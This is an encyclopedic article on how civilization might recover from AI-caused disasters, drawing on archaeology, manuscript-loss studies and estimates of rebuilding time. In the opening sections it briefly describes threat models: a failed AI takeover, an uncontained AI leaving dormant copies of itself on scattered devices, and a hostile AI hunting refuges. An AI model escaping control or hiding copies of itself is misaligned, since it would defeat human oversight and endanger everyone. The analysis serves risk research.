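# How civilization could recover after an AI-caused disaster: institutions, refuges and stores of knowledge

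## What recovery means and which AI disasters leave room for it

Civilizational recovery is the rebuilding of a technological society by survivors of the disaster that caused its collapse. Researchers ask what survivors would need, including food, seed, tools, written knowledge, practised skills, working institutions and a safe place to start. Most of their work concerns nuclear war, volcanic eruptions or pandemics. Much less of it deals with disasters that artificial intelligence might cause, which could take different forms. An AI system could do enormous damage in a failed attempt to seize control. A government could switch off its own networks to stop an AI system. A society could also lose AI services that it had forgotten how to do without.

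*Collapse* is a large and lasting loss of population, institutions and technical capacity across a society. Some definitions are narrower. The *civilizational collapse* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, applies the term only to a drastic decline across essentially the entire world. A *catastrophic setback* is a disaster that returns civilization to the technology of at least 100 years earlier. In 2026, that would mean the technology of 1926 or before, which included radio and tractors but not penicillin or the transistor. After such a setback, people would eventually have to develop advanced AI again, and the extra risk of permanent ruin in that second attempt is called *Sisyphus risk*.

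A *refuge* is a place that people prepare so that those inside survive a global disaster and can help rebuild. A *knowledge store* is a collection of information kept for future use, on paper, film, metal, glass or digital media. No store can fully hold *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people pass on by practice. A manual can list the steps for restarting a dead power grid, but operators learn to recognize that a turbine sounds wrong by working near turbines for years. This is one argument for putting trained people into a refuge along with the books.

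### Recovery to what level?

*Recovery* means regaining a stated earlier level of population, industry or institutions. The word is close to useless when nobody states the level, because a country that loses its electricity could still farm but harvest much less. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, modeled how present yields of corn, rice, soybean and wheat depend on fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and climate, then predicted yields after a worldwide loss of industry. In the first year, while farmers ration their remaining fertilizer, pesticides and fuel, predicted yields fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once those stocks run out, the fall is 35% to 48%. The true losses are probably larger, because the team had no usable data on improved crop varieties and left them out.

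Whether such a country has recovered ten years later depends on the standard used. It might be able to feed everyone still living there after a few harvests, but it won't regain its old yield per hectare until someone makes nitrogen fertilizer on an industrial scale again. It may be unable to manufacture advanced computer chips for generations, though most countries couldn't do that before the disaster either.

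*How long until recovery after collapse?*, part of an ongoing literature review on collapse, makes the answer depend on how complex the society was at the start, how much it lost and how much it wants to regain. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a modelling paper, measures recovery by the fraction of its former capacity that a civilization regains and how long that takes. A society that regains 90% in four centuries and one that regains half in forty years have both recovered in some sense, and which did better depends on what one wanted. The fraction still doesn't show which things came back, since population, industry and courts of law need not return together. The modelling paper treats both numbers as things people can change in advance, for instance with "recovery kits" of essential knowledge.

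### Five kinds of disruption

Most AI accidents do not call for recovery of this kind. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, describes a wide range of futures between abundance and extinction in which AI incidents are frequent and expensive. Earlier RAND work estimated that plausible incidents could cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, and Jackson judges that even the largest would fall well below a national or global catastrophe. The five disruptions described below are either much rarer and worse than these incidents or much slower.

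The most violent of these disasters is a failed AI takeover, or an attack that people carry out with AI's help, that wrecks power grids and industry. It destroys transformers, control systems and factories, including chip plants, and hunger then kills people who survived the attack itself. Farmland, seed, printed books, existing chips and most buildings survive, along with the survivors' skills, but the chips lack reliable power and can't be replaced. Repair would be slow even with help, because large power transformers are often custom-built and take 12 to 24 months to produce in a normally working economy, according to Moersdorf and colleagues. The damage would also be uneven. In their model, some yields fall by up to 75% in Europe, the Americas and parts of Asia, while most African countries lose much less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs. If the fighting included nuclear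 weapons, these losses would add to those of a nuclear war.

A deliberate shutdown, in which authorities switch off networks, data centres or, at the extreme, the electricity supply to stop an AI that is out of control, starts from a far better position. On the first day people, crops, books, skills and nearly all the hardware are intact, though the harm grows with every week that the power stays off. The peculiar difficulty is ending the shutdown, because for some time nobody can be sure that the hardware is safe to turn back on. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating it, and warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices. If it did, lifting the shutdown too early would let the AI get out of control again.

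If AI providers suddenly fail or withdraw their services, ordinary computers keep working, but organizations lose the systems that did the work they had handed over to AI. Their staff may no longer have the skills to do that work, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how fast such skills fade.

How much would stop today depends on how heavily businesses rely on AI. Their use of it is widespread, but it was still light at the start of 2026. Using payment data from the company Ramp, the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses that paid for an AI product in September 2026 at more than half. The US Census Bureau gets lower figures because it asks a stricter question, about use in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts these figures up to October, with 40.7% for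 firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They were describing past use at the beginning of 2026, so their answers may well understate reliance at the end of the year.

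On September 3, 2026, the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, from three competing companies, failed at the same time. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from the United States alone. The providers identified no common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the failures were a coincidence or the result of an unnoticed dependency. The answer matters to any business that keeps one chatbot as the backup for another, because a shared dependency could disable both. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event disables several backups at once because they share a weakness.

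In a *corrupted record*, false or machine-made material has spread so far through databases, textbooks, medical files and software that users can no longer tell what is reliable. People, buildings, crops and chips are unharmed. Anyone who trained before the trouble began still has their skills, and books from before that date become more valuable. But knowledge stores are also at risk, because an archivist who copies the record too late preserves the errors. A nurse may do more harm with a wrong dosage table than with none, and it could take years for anyone to notice.

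The last kind is a slow decline. Suppose that, after several frightening episodes with AI, a movement against technology wins a lasting ban, while birth rates keep falling. Over a century or two, industries close because they lack workers and customers, and chip-making is probably among the first to go. Fields stay fertile, and books and buildings last as long as somebody looks after them. But skills are gradually lost as workers retire with no apprentices to replace them, and the chips that still work are old and rare.

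Writers on existential risk have often assumed that the population would grow again after a decline. A forum post, *irrecoverable collapse*, challenges that assumption by citing two essays, one by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears and the other by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, which argue that human populations do not automatically grow as they did over the last few centuries. This removes a reason to expect regrowth but does not show that the population would stay small. Whether it would regrow also matters for sudden disasters, because a population that stays small may never have enough people to spare for specialized industry.

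### What nuclear war and pandemics can and cannot teach

*Civilisation resilience*, an overview by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, uses nuclear war and the nuclear winter after it as its worked example, and cautions that very little research exists even on that. Research on AI and research on survival have also developed separately. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, grouped the literature by which documents cite the same references, and found AI in one cluster, pandemics in another, and resilience and food security in a third.

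These hazards differ in how they physically cause harm. After a large nuclear war, soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail even where no bomb fell, so it helps to be far south and to have a varied climate and factories that can make unusual foods. A pandemic kills people but leaves machines intact. Distance helps here too, as do closed borders. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, cites excess deaths during Covid-19 of 64.8 per 100,000 on islands and 194.3 elsewhere. Most AI disasters would neither block sunlight nor spread disease. The harm would travel through networks and shared suppliers, so being an island gives little protection to a place that depends on the same cloud provider as everyone else.

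That review covers large cyberattacks but not AI, and its findings on the loss of infrastructure carry over fairly well to a failed takeover or a shutdown. Places that rely least on digital technology cope best. Ukraine, for example, could put its grid under manual control after Russian attacks disrupted the digital parts, an option that operators of more modern grids are less likely to have. However, a strong industrial base helps against almost every other hazard, and it tends to come with more digital technology. Jehn and colleagues found no place on Earth that is resilient to every hazard they considered. These findings are of little help with a corrupted record, which has no close parallel in nuclear war or disease.

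### Where recovery stops being possible

After some AI disasters, nobody would be left to rebuild, or the survivors would not be free to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), which analyzes how AI could cause a permanent disaster, distinguishes three outcomes. Extinction is the death of every human being. In irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses all meaningful influence over its future and every realistic means of regaining it, though people may live in material comfort.

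Recovery is impossible after human extinction and, by definition, after permanent disempowerment, even if the seed vaults are full. Irreversible collapse is harder to recognize, because a society's failure to rebuild for three hundred years does not prove that it never will. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim of permanence needs separate evidence of why restoration would remain impossible.

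An AI that was still active and hostile would defeat most preparations, even if many people were alive. Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control disasters into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible, and plans for recovery only in the first kind, after someone has eliminated the threat. People who stock a refuge generally expect the disaster to end, because soot settles and epidemics burn out. A hostile AI could keep searching for the refuge, or bring down each power line as soon as a crew had repaired it. The overview by 80,000 Hours is optimistic about nuclear war partly because some scattered groups of survivors could pull through even if others died out. An AI that hunted all the groups at once would remove that advantage.

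Short of those limits, the chance of coming through is a matter of degree, and Sienicki and Sienicki define it without putting a number on it. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and let E be the event that at least one of the three endpoints occurs. Then

Q = P(not E | C)

is the probability of avoiding all three, given that the catastrophe has happened. Refuges, seed vaults and archives are attempts to raise Q. Nobody can work it out by estimating the chance of avoiding each endpoint and multiplying the three results, because the endpoints share causes and are not independent.

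Nor does Q give the total risk, which is

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

The last term covers cases in which humanity permanently loses control of its future without a catastrophe, for example by handing over one decision after another. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 80%, the first term is 2%. Adding 3% for gradual disempowerment brings the total to 5%. Better refuges that raised Q to 90% would lower the total to 4%, but even the best refuges would not reduce the 3% from gradual disempowerment.

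Q can even fall while the world gets safer. If ten of a hundred possible futures contain an AI catastrophe, and eight of those catastrophes are recoverable, Q is 80%. Suppose a new safeguard prevents six of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the unrecoverable ones. Two of the remaining three are recoverable, so Q drops to 67%, even though the number of unrecoverable catastrophes has halved from two to one.

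## What archaeology and history show about recovery

Nobody has yet had to recover from an AI catastrophe, so the evidence on recovery comes from archaeology and history. Nearly all of it concerns people who had no electricity. Some of it is about population size, and some is about people's skills.

### Population downturns over 30,000 years

For most of the human past nobody took a census, so archaeologists estimate population changes by counting radiocarbon dates. Charcoal, bone and shell contain carbon-14, which decays at a known rate, and the amount left shows roughly when the plant or animal died. A larger population burns more wood and leaves more rubbish. If a region yields many samples from one century and few from the next, its population probably fell.

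Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, applied this reasoning to 16 regions between the Arctic and the tropics, across 30,000 years. They worked with more than 40,000 dates, according to Zimmer (2024) in the New York Times.

A radiocarbon date corresponds to a spread of possible calendar years, because the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied. For each region, the team pooled dates from the same site that lay within 50 radiocarbon years of each other, so that a heavily excavated village would not seem more populous than it was. They then added the spreads into a single curve, called a *summed probability distribution*. Next, they fitted steady exponential growth to the region's dates and simulated a thousand sets of dates that such growth could have produced. They counted a downturn wherever the real curve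 dropped below the range that held 90% of the simulated curves, and found 154.

Two scores describe each downturn. Let b be the height of the curve at the start, x its lowest point and e its height at the end. Then

Resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

Resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

If the curve falls from 100 to 60 and ends at 90, resistance is 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. A complete return to the starting level gives a resilience of 1, and no recovery gives 0. However, the formula gives low scores to populations that end up much larger than before. A fall from 100 to 60 followed by a rise to 150 gives −0.11, which is lower than the score for no recovery. That is why Korea, the central plains of China and the Caribbean have unusually low resilience scores, although their populations seem to have recovered faster than most.

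The median downturn lasted 98 years. Of the 154 downturns, 47 lasted 50 years or less, 48 lasted between 100 and 500 years, and 29 lasted more than 500 years. Activity fell by more than half in about a third of the downturns. The slowest decline, which began in the Near East 8,200 years ago, took 2,070 years to reach its lowest point.

The 98 years measure how long the curve took to re-enter the expected range, not how long people needed to recover. In 86% of cases the curve was still below its starting level at that point, though in 63 of the 154 it had regained at least 90% of that level. Often another downturn began before the curve had fully returned. Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse?* treats the durations as recovery times and puts most of them at 100 to 500 years, but fewer than a third fall in that band.

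The study's best-known result is that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one (resistance) and came closer to their old level afterwards (resilience). Frequency explained about 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience, and the final models included none of the other factors the team tested. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors learned how to cope and taught their descendants, but the radiocarbon data don't show whether they did.

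Part of the link between frequency and resistance may come from how the paper calculates frequency. For each downturn, it divides the running count of downturns in the region by the length of that downturn. Short downturns therefore automatically get a high frequency score, and they usually have less time to become deep. The Cape region of South Africa had 17 downturns in 9,950 years, fewer than two per millennium, yet its median score, given as a logarithm, corresponds to at least eleven. The running count also rises towards the present, where more material survives and smaller dips become detectable.

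*A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (Heaton, Al-assam and Bard, 2025) advises archaeologists to stop using summed probability distributions. The method dates each sample independently of the others, makes irregularities in the calibration curve look like booms and busts, and gives no sound measure of its own uncertainty. The samples are also not random. Excavators prefer to date the oldest and youngest layers of a site, well-funded projects produce more dates than poor ones, and older material has had longer to decay. Riris and colleagues addressed part of this criticism by fitting their growth model to the dates themselves, including the dating errors, but they still used the summed curves to identify downturns. Their broad finding that declines were frequent and lasted decades or centuries is more reliable than the exact median.

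Even a perfect curve of dates could not show whether anybody in a region could still read or smelt copper, and fewer dates may mean that people moved away. The causes of the downturns are also very different from anything AI might do. The team attributes 48 downturns to the environment, most often to drought, 33 to a mix of environment and culture, and eight to culture alone. It could not identify a cause for the other 65. Riris was reluctant to give Zimmer any advice for the present, and the Princeton historian John Haldon, who had no part in the study, told Zimmer that "it's not going to help us at present."

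### How long states and institutions took to grow

A population can regrow without rebuilding its states, markets or bureaucracies. *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution* (Wand and Hoyer, 2024) examines how long these took to develop originally. It uses Seshat, a databank that records over 200 variables for more than 370 past polities at 100-year intervals. Seshat's measures of social scale, administrative hierarchy, money, record-keeping and other features tend to rise together, and a single index captures 77% of the variation in the nine main measures.

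Wand and Hoyer rescaled this index to run from 0 to 1 and lined the regions up by the century in which each first crossed a threshold between low and high complexity. Upper Egypt and Crete can then share one time axis, although their growth happened in different periods. An S-shaped curve fits the result:

f(t) = a / (1 + exp(−c(t − d))) + b

Here b is the low plateau, a + b the high one, c the steepness and d the midpoint. The climb from one plateau to the other takes about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 with a looser definition of where the plateaus begin. A curve fitted to a random half of the data predicts the other half well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The score was only 0.30 when Wand and Hoyer fitted the curve to earlier centuries and used it to predict roughly the last thousand years.

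The 2,500-year figure measures first growth, but survivors of a collapse would not be starting from there. They would have domesticated crops, iron tools, ruins to salvage and at least some memory of how institutions such as tax offices work. Some regions in the study did go through crises in which complexity dropped sharply and later came back, but Wand and Hoyer did not time those recoveries. The figure also covers only regions that crossed the threshold, which excludes 12 of the 35, including all those in Oceania. Most of the data stop before 1850. Similar results elsewhere add little independent confirmation, because six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity reviewed in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* also draw on Seshat.

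The study is more directly useful on how long institutions last. In the period when each region crossed the threshold, its political institutions lasted about 500 years on average without a major break, and broader cultural continuity lasted a little over a thousand. The longest-lasting institutions, in Crete and in Susiana in south-western Iran, continued unbroken for around 1,700 years, but no region kept the same institutions throughout its whole rise to the threshold. A knowledge store that depends on the same government for a thousand years would need that government to last about twice the average.

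Some institutions outlived the states around them. *Cypro-Minoan and Its Writers* (Donnelly 2024) describes how Mesopotamian scribal schools kept similar curricula for about 3,000 years. Pupils in different centuries and cities learned to make tablets so alike that only experts can readily tell them apart. The schools taught a skill that successive governments wanted to pay for.

### Writing after the palaces fell

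From about 1400 to 1190 BCE, clerks in the Mycenaean palaces of Greece and Crete recorded an early form of Greek on clay tablets, in a script now called Linear B. On the conventional view, which Waal (2024) summarizes in *Closing the Gap*, the script was used only for palace administration. It disappeared when the palaces fell. Palaima's *Comments on Mycenaean Literacy* (1987) describes a "sudden and absolute loss of writing", and lists this and the complete absence of public inscriptions among the reasons for thinking that few people outside the palaces could write. Greeks on the mainland then left no known writing for about four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. During that time they continued to speak Greek, farm and recite poetry.

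On Cyprus, writing survived the same upheaval. The island's script, Cypro-Minoan, remains undeciphered, but the inscribed objects show who used it. Donnelly counts only around 300 inscriptions of more than one sign, and over 1,500 single signs on vessels. People cut them into jar handles, bronze tools, metal bowls and clay balls, often trade goods, and seem to have learned to write outside formal schools. As administrative centres around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed, many of their scripts vanished, while the scripts that overseas traders used, such as the Phoenician alphabet, often survived.

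The written record on Cyprus has a later gap of about a hundred years, after which a reformed version of the script appears, according to Things That Talk's *Cypro-Minoan syllabary*. As *Syllabic scripts and languages in 2nd millennium BC* (2012) describes, Greek speakers on the island then used local scripts to write a dialect descended from Mycenaean Greek. Mycenaean Greek was the language of the palaces, and its own script had been lost in Greece.

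The evidence is too thin to conclude that knowledge lasts when traders hold it and is lost when officials do. *Aegean Bronze Age literacy and its consequences* raises the possibility that Mycenaeans also wrote on parchment or papyrus, which would have rotted. The Cypriots demonstrably kept the habit of marking objects, but nobody can say whether they also kept a literature. The Mesopotamian schools were as official as the palace offices, and lasted far longer. Linear B probably died out because a handful of palaces employed everyone who could write it, and those palaces fell within a short time of each other, which engineers would call a common-cause failure.

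### Crafts and books after Rome

Britain after about 410, when Roman government there ended, is harder to explain. Its potters were numerous and scattered, yet within a few decades the large workshops that made wheel-thrown pottery had closed. Builders stopped using mortared stone and tiled roofs, and new coins stopped arriving. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), argued that the economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came. The potters still knew their trade at first, but without the army, the towns and the coinage they could no longer live by selling pots, and after a generation without apprentices nobody was left to teach the craft.

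Craftsmen from abroad brought the skills back. Bede, the Northumbrian monk and historian, wrote that the abbot Benedict Biscop brought masons from Gaul in the 670s to build a stone church at Wearmouth, then sent for glaziers, who taught their craft to the local people. This tacit knowledge was available because craftsmen in Gaul had kept it.

Books were easier to preserve, but somebody had to copy them. Monks did much of this work in western Europe because their communities needed books for worship and study, and they borrowed from each other to get them. Many Latin classics survive only because of copies that monks made in the eighth and ninth centuries. But copyists chose what to keep, and sometimes erased one text to write another. In the thirteenth century, a scribe scraped down a copy of works by the Greek mathematician Archimedes and used the parchment for a prayer book. One of the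 erased works, *The Method*, is known from no other manuscript.

A medieval text survived if, every few centuries, someone paid to have it copied or translated. In Baghdad, from the eighth century to the tenth, caliphs, officials and physicians of the Abbasid empire paid translators to put Greek medicine, mathematics and philosophy into Arabic. Hunayn ibn Ishaq, the most famous of these translators, wrote that he searched Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt for one book by the physician Galen and found about half of it, in Damascus. Three books of Apollonius's treatise on conic sections survive only in Arabic translation. The patrons had little use for Greek plays or histories, so the translators mostly skipped them.

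### Estimating how many books were lost

Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, put numbers on such losses for one kind of writing, medieval stories of heroes and knights in six languages. They borrowed a method that ecologists use for species they have failed to spot. Each story counts as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen. With f₁ for the number of works that survive in exactly one manuscript and f₂ for those that survive in exactly two, the number of lost works is at least about

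f₁² / (2f₂)

For the six languages together, f₁ is 326 and f₂ is 143, which gives an estimate of 372 lost works in addition to the 799 known ones. About 68% of the works survive, with an uncertainty range of 63% to 74%. A related calculation estimates that there were originally about 40,600 manuscripts, of which 3,648 (9%) remain. Earlier estimates from medieval library catalogues put manuscript survival at about 7%. The method gives a minimum estimate of losses, so the real losses may be higher.

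| Language | Works that survive | Manuscripts that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Irish | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| German | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| French | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Dutch | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| English | 38.6% | 4.9% |

Europe lost nine out of ten manuscripts but only about a third of the stories, because most stories existed in several copies. The totals imply an average of about 35 manuscripts per story. If every story had had 35, and each manuscript had had an independent 9% chance of surviving, about 96% of the stories would have survived. Fewer did, partly because copies were unevenly spread among the stories and partly because one library fire can destroy many manuscripts at once.

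Kestemont and colleagues emphasize how unevenly copies were spread across works. French literature was large, but many of its works circulated in very few copies. Irish and Icelandic scribes copied works more evenly, and a larger share of their works survived. The team suggests that island cultures may preserve their heritage better, as islands do with some species, and supports this with simulations in which less connected communities produce a more even spread. The team's own figures cast doubt on the island explanation. English literature, also from an island, had the lowest survival rate, while German literature, on the mainland, survived almost as well as Irish.

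A scrap of parchment from a book's binding counts as a surviving manuscript in these figures. That is reasonable for a romance, but half a recipe for nitric acid might not be enough to make the acid.

### When many users are enough

The idea that knowledge survives when many independent groups use it fits Cyprus and the romances fairly well. Britain shows why the groups need to be independent. Its hundreds of potters could have replaced one another if some had died, but they all relied on the same customers, whom they couldn't replace. A modern equivalent might be a trade with practitioners in every city who all need the same imported part.

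A small, isolated group can lose a skill by chance, for example if its two best practitioners die before they have trained anyone. Kestemont and colleagues discuss this as a known problem in the study of cultural evolution, along with the opposite finding that sparse connections between groups can help cultural variety last. Together, these findings suggest that several refuge communities, each big enough to train successors and in occasional contact, would keep more skills than one large settlement or many tiny ones.

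These cases don't cleanly test whether a skill survives because many people have it. People copy what they find useful, so a widely held skill may survive because it is useful. The sample also leaves out lost skills that left no trace, since historians know of lost knowledge only when something remains, such as a pot that nobody could make later or the title of a book in a catalogue.

### Whether collapse was always bad for people

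The losses described so far were those of potters, scribes and readers. Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, argues that many ordinary people had much less to lose, and that some gained. In an essay for Aeon, Kemp points out that accounts of collapse come mostly from the elites who suffered from it. Ankhtifi, a governor in southern Egypt around 2100 BCE, left an inscription that describes parents eating their children in a famine and glorifies his own deeds during the crisis. Archaeologists have found little convincing evidence of mass starvation, and non-elite tombs became richer and more common in those years. In Sumer, the end of the state freed peasants from heavy taxes, forced labour and crowded, disease-ridden towns. The Maya collapse took three centuries. Death rates rose by 10% to 15% and some cities emptied, but others flourished.

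Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) extends this argument to the whole history of states, which it treats largely as systems of domination.

Ward-Perkins's evidence from Britain counts against the view that collapse benefits ordinary people. Ordinary households had good pots and dry roofs under Rome, and they lost them. Richer graves in Egypt might mean that ordinary families had grown wealthier, or only that they could now bury goods their rulers had once reserved for themselves. Survivors can also end up better fed because so many others have died that fewer people share the same land. Kemp concedes that the archaeological record is often too thin for firm conclusions, which weakens positive accounts of collapse as much as negative ones.

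Kemp is as pessimistic as anyone about the present day. People now depend on infrastructure that their ancestors never had. When New York lost power in July 1977, crowds looted shops, police arrested 4,500 people and 550 officers were hurt, whereas most residents would hardly have noticed a loss of electricity in 1877. Groups and institutions now hold so much of the knowledge individuals once had that most people couldn't explain how a zip works. Weapons are also more destructive, and failures spread further through networks.

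The blackout is the weakest of these arguments. New York also had a blackout in 1965, with very little looting, and Kemp attributes part of what happened in 1977 to the city's financial troubles. The point about knowledge is stronger, and the case of Britain supports it. Specialists there lost their skills once the system that fed them was gone.

### How far the old cases carry over

Before industrialization, 50% to 80% of people worked in agriculture, according to Jehn. When an ancient state fell, most of its subjects already knew how to produce food and had the tools. In a rich country today, only a small minority have those skills and tools, and they rely on fuel and fertilizer that other people make. So the mildness of some ancient collapses is poor evidence that a modern one would be mild.

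Nearly every recovery of a lost skill in these cases also needed help from neighbours. Greeks got the alphabet from Phoenicians, and Northumbrians got glass from Gaul. Jehn gives the modern example of China, which cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in some 50 years by using technology that other countries had already developed. History would be fairly encouraging after an AI disaster that spared part of the world. If chip plants and power grids failed everywhere at once, there would be no unaffected region to provide this help.

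Digital copying makes it easy to keep more than one copy of a text, but a thousand copies held by one cloud provider would be lost with it, much as a thousand books in one library would be. Digital files also need more upkeep than parchment. A romance forgotten in a chest for three centuries could still be legible to whoever opened it, while a file needs a working machine and the right software. A digital archive can be neglected for much less time, and how long depends on the storage medium.

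Editors of manuscripts have a method for finding errors in corrupted records. Scribes made mistakes and later scribes copied them, so editors compare manuscripts that descend through separate lines of copying. An error made in one line will usually be missing from the others. This fails when every surviving copy goes back to the same faulty one. A society whose databases had filled up with false material could make the same kind of comparison if it had collections that stopped taking in new text at different dates and never updated from each other.

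## Arguments and simulations about the odds of rebuilding

People have often regained lost skills, but no historical recovery began with the whole world in ruins, so estimates of the odds of recovering from a global collapse rest mostly on reasoning. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews, the philosopher Toby Ord reports that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at about 10%.

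The philosopher William MacAskill, author of *What We Owe the Future*, is one of the optimists. MacAskill considers a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of people and leaves 8 million alive, and puts the chance of eventually regaining today's level of technology at well over 95%, though the estimate has no deadline.

### From hunting and gathering back to factories

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher and podcast host, set out a detailed case for this kind of optimism in a draft from 2019 and 2020. The draft is not independent support for MacAskill's number, because MacAskill advised on the project and Rodriguez contributed to MacAskill's book. Lewis Dartnell, author of *The Knowledge*, a guide to restarting civilization, supervised the draft and also contributed to MacAskill's book.

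Rodriguez starts from a bad case, in which the survivors' descendants have lost industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. Rodriguez expects farming to return first, within years wherever the climate allows. People in several regions invented it independently after the climate stabilized about 11,700 years ago, so it probably doesn't depend on rare luck.

Industry is the harder step, because it has arisen only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Historians disagree about whether Britain had something rare. Some think a growing market was enough, and that Rome or Song-dynasty China could have industrialized with better luck. Others think it also took the resources of an empire, or institutions and a culture that rewarded invention. Rodriguez doesn't try to settle the dispute and treats the arrival of the right conditions as random, with the same chance every year:

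P(industry within t years) = 1 − exp(−t / m)

Here m is the average wait for industry once farming exists. The best guess for m is 10,000 years, roughly how long industry took the first time, which would put 90% of waits between 500 and 30,000 years. In the pessimistic version, Britain was very lucky to industrialize when it did, and m is 90,000 years.

But survivors would inherit a great deal. They could melt down scrap instead of smelting ore, copy a generator from a wreck and read about germs in a library. Engineers spent 200 to 300 years perfecting the first precise metal screw threads, while a survivor who finds one good lead screw can use it to cut many more. Rodriguez guesses how much each factor would speed up or slow down a second industrial revolution:

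| Factor | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and surviving goods | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Knowledge, from books and memory | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 2.7, and multiplying the high ends gives 90. Dividing the 10,000-year wait by these numbers gives Rodriguez's best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. Dividing 90,000 years by the same numbers gives the pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

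Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, a part Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that part, the multiplier would range from about 0.5 to 9, so the second industrial revolution could take twice as long as the first. The ranges are also too narrow, because Rodriguez applies the speed-up only to the average wait. The formula allows an unlucky wait of 30,000 years, which the smallest speed-up would shorten to about 11,000 years.

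Survivors seem more likely to turn against technology after an AI disaster than after a volcanic eruption. Rodriguez still expects this to slow recovery by a tenth at most, because a larger effect would require every group of survivors to reject technology for centuries. Enforcing a worldwide ban would itself take advanced weapons and surveillance.

Rodriguez finally converts these times into odds. The genus *Homo* has lasted long enough that the chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 per year. Rodriguez concludes that humanity has a 97% to 99.99% chance of rebuilding before a natural disaster wipes it out. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone is shorter and allows a risk as high as 1 in 14,000 per year, which lowers the pessimistic case to between 32% and 93%.

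All these percentages give only the chance that people survive until industry returns, assuming it returns on schedule. They leave out the possibility that a ruined climate or a lack of fuel would make industry impossible to rebuild, however long people survived. Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after writing it, and warned that some parts were probably substantially wrong and that stagnation now seemed somewhat more likely.

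### Why Jehn's timescale is longer

Florian Jehn roughly estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a modern industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn allows about 2,000 years for farming to become established, 2,500 for complex states to develop (a figure from Wand and Hoyer's historical data), and 500 for industrialization, which Jehn dates from the decline in the share of workers in farming after about 1500.

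Both estimates start with hunter-gatherers, but in Rodriguez's they have libraries and scrapyards. Jehn adds up how long each stage took, under favorable conditions, for people who had never seen it done. Rodriguez assumes that farming returns within a few years and that every later stage also goes faster. If survivors kept their farms and towns, only the last 500 years of Jehn's estimate would apply, which is well within Rodriguez's best guess.

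A recovery as slow as the one Jehn describes is compatible with MacAskill's 95% estimate, because at a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 per year, people would have a 99.4% chance of lasting 5,000 years. Jehn and MacAskill disagree about whether recovery would go beyond preindustrial life at all. Jehn thinks a return to that stage is likely within a few thousand years, but that anything further is quite uncertain. Ord considers a deeper collapse, in which no civilization is left anywhere, and finds it reassuring that civilization arose independently more than five times.

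Population is another source of disagreement. At 1% growth a year, a rate Rodriguez associates with farming societies, 8 million people would become 8 billion in about 700 years. Premodern farming populations grew far more slowly over the long run, and at 0.1% a year the same regrowth would take about 7,000 years. The post *irrecoverable collapse* warns that the population might not regrow at all, and adds Geruso and Spears's argument that technological progress depends on population. If so, failing to rebuild would keep the population small, which would in turn make rebuilding harder.

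### Coal and ores

Britain industrialized with coal from near the surface, and people have since burned much of the coal, oil and gas that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez argues that plenty of accessible coal remains. North Antelope Rochelle, a surface mine in the United States, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. In the interviews that 80,000 Hours collected, Dartnell agrees about coal but expects survivors to struggle to get oil.

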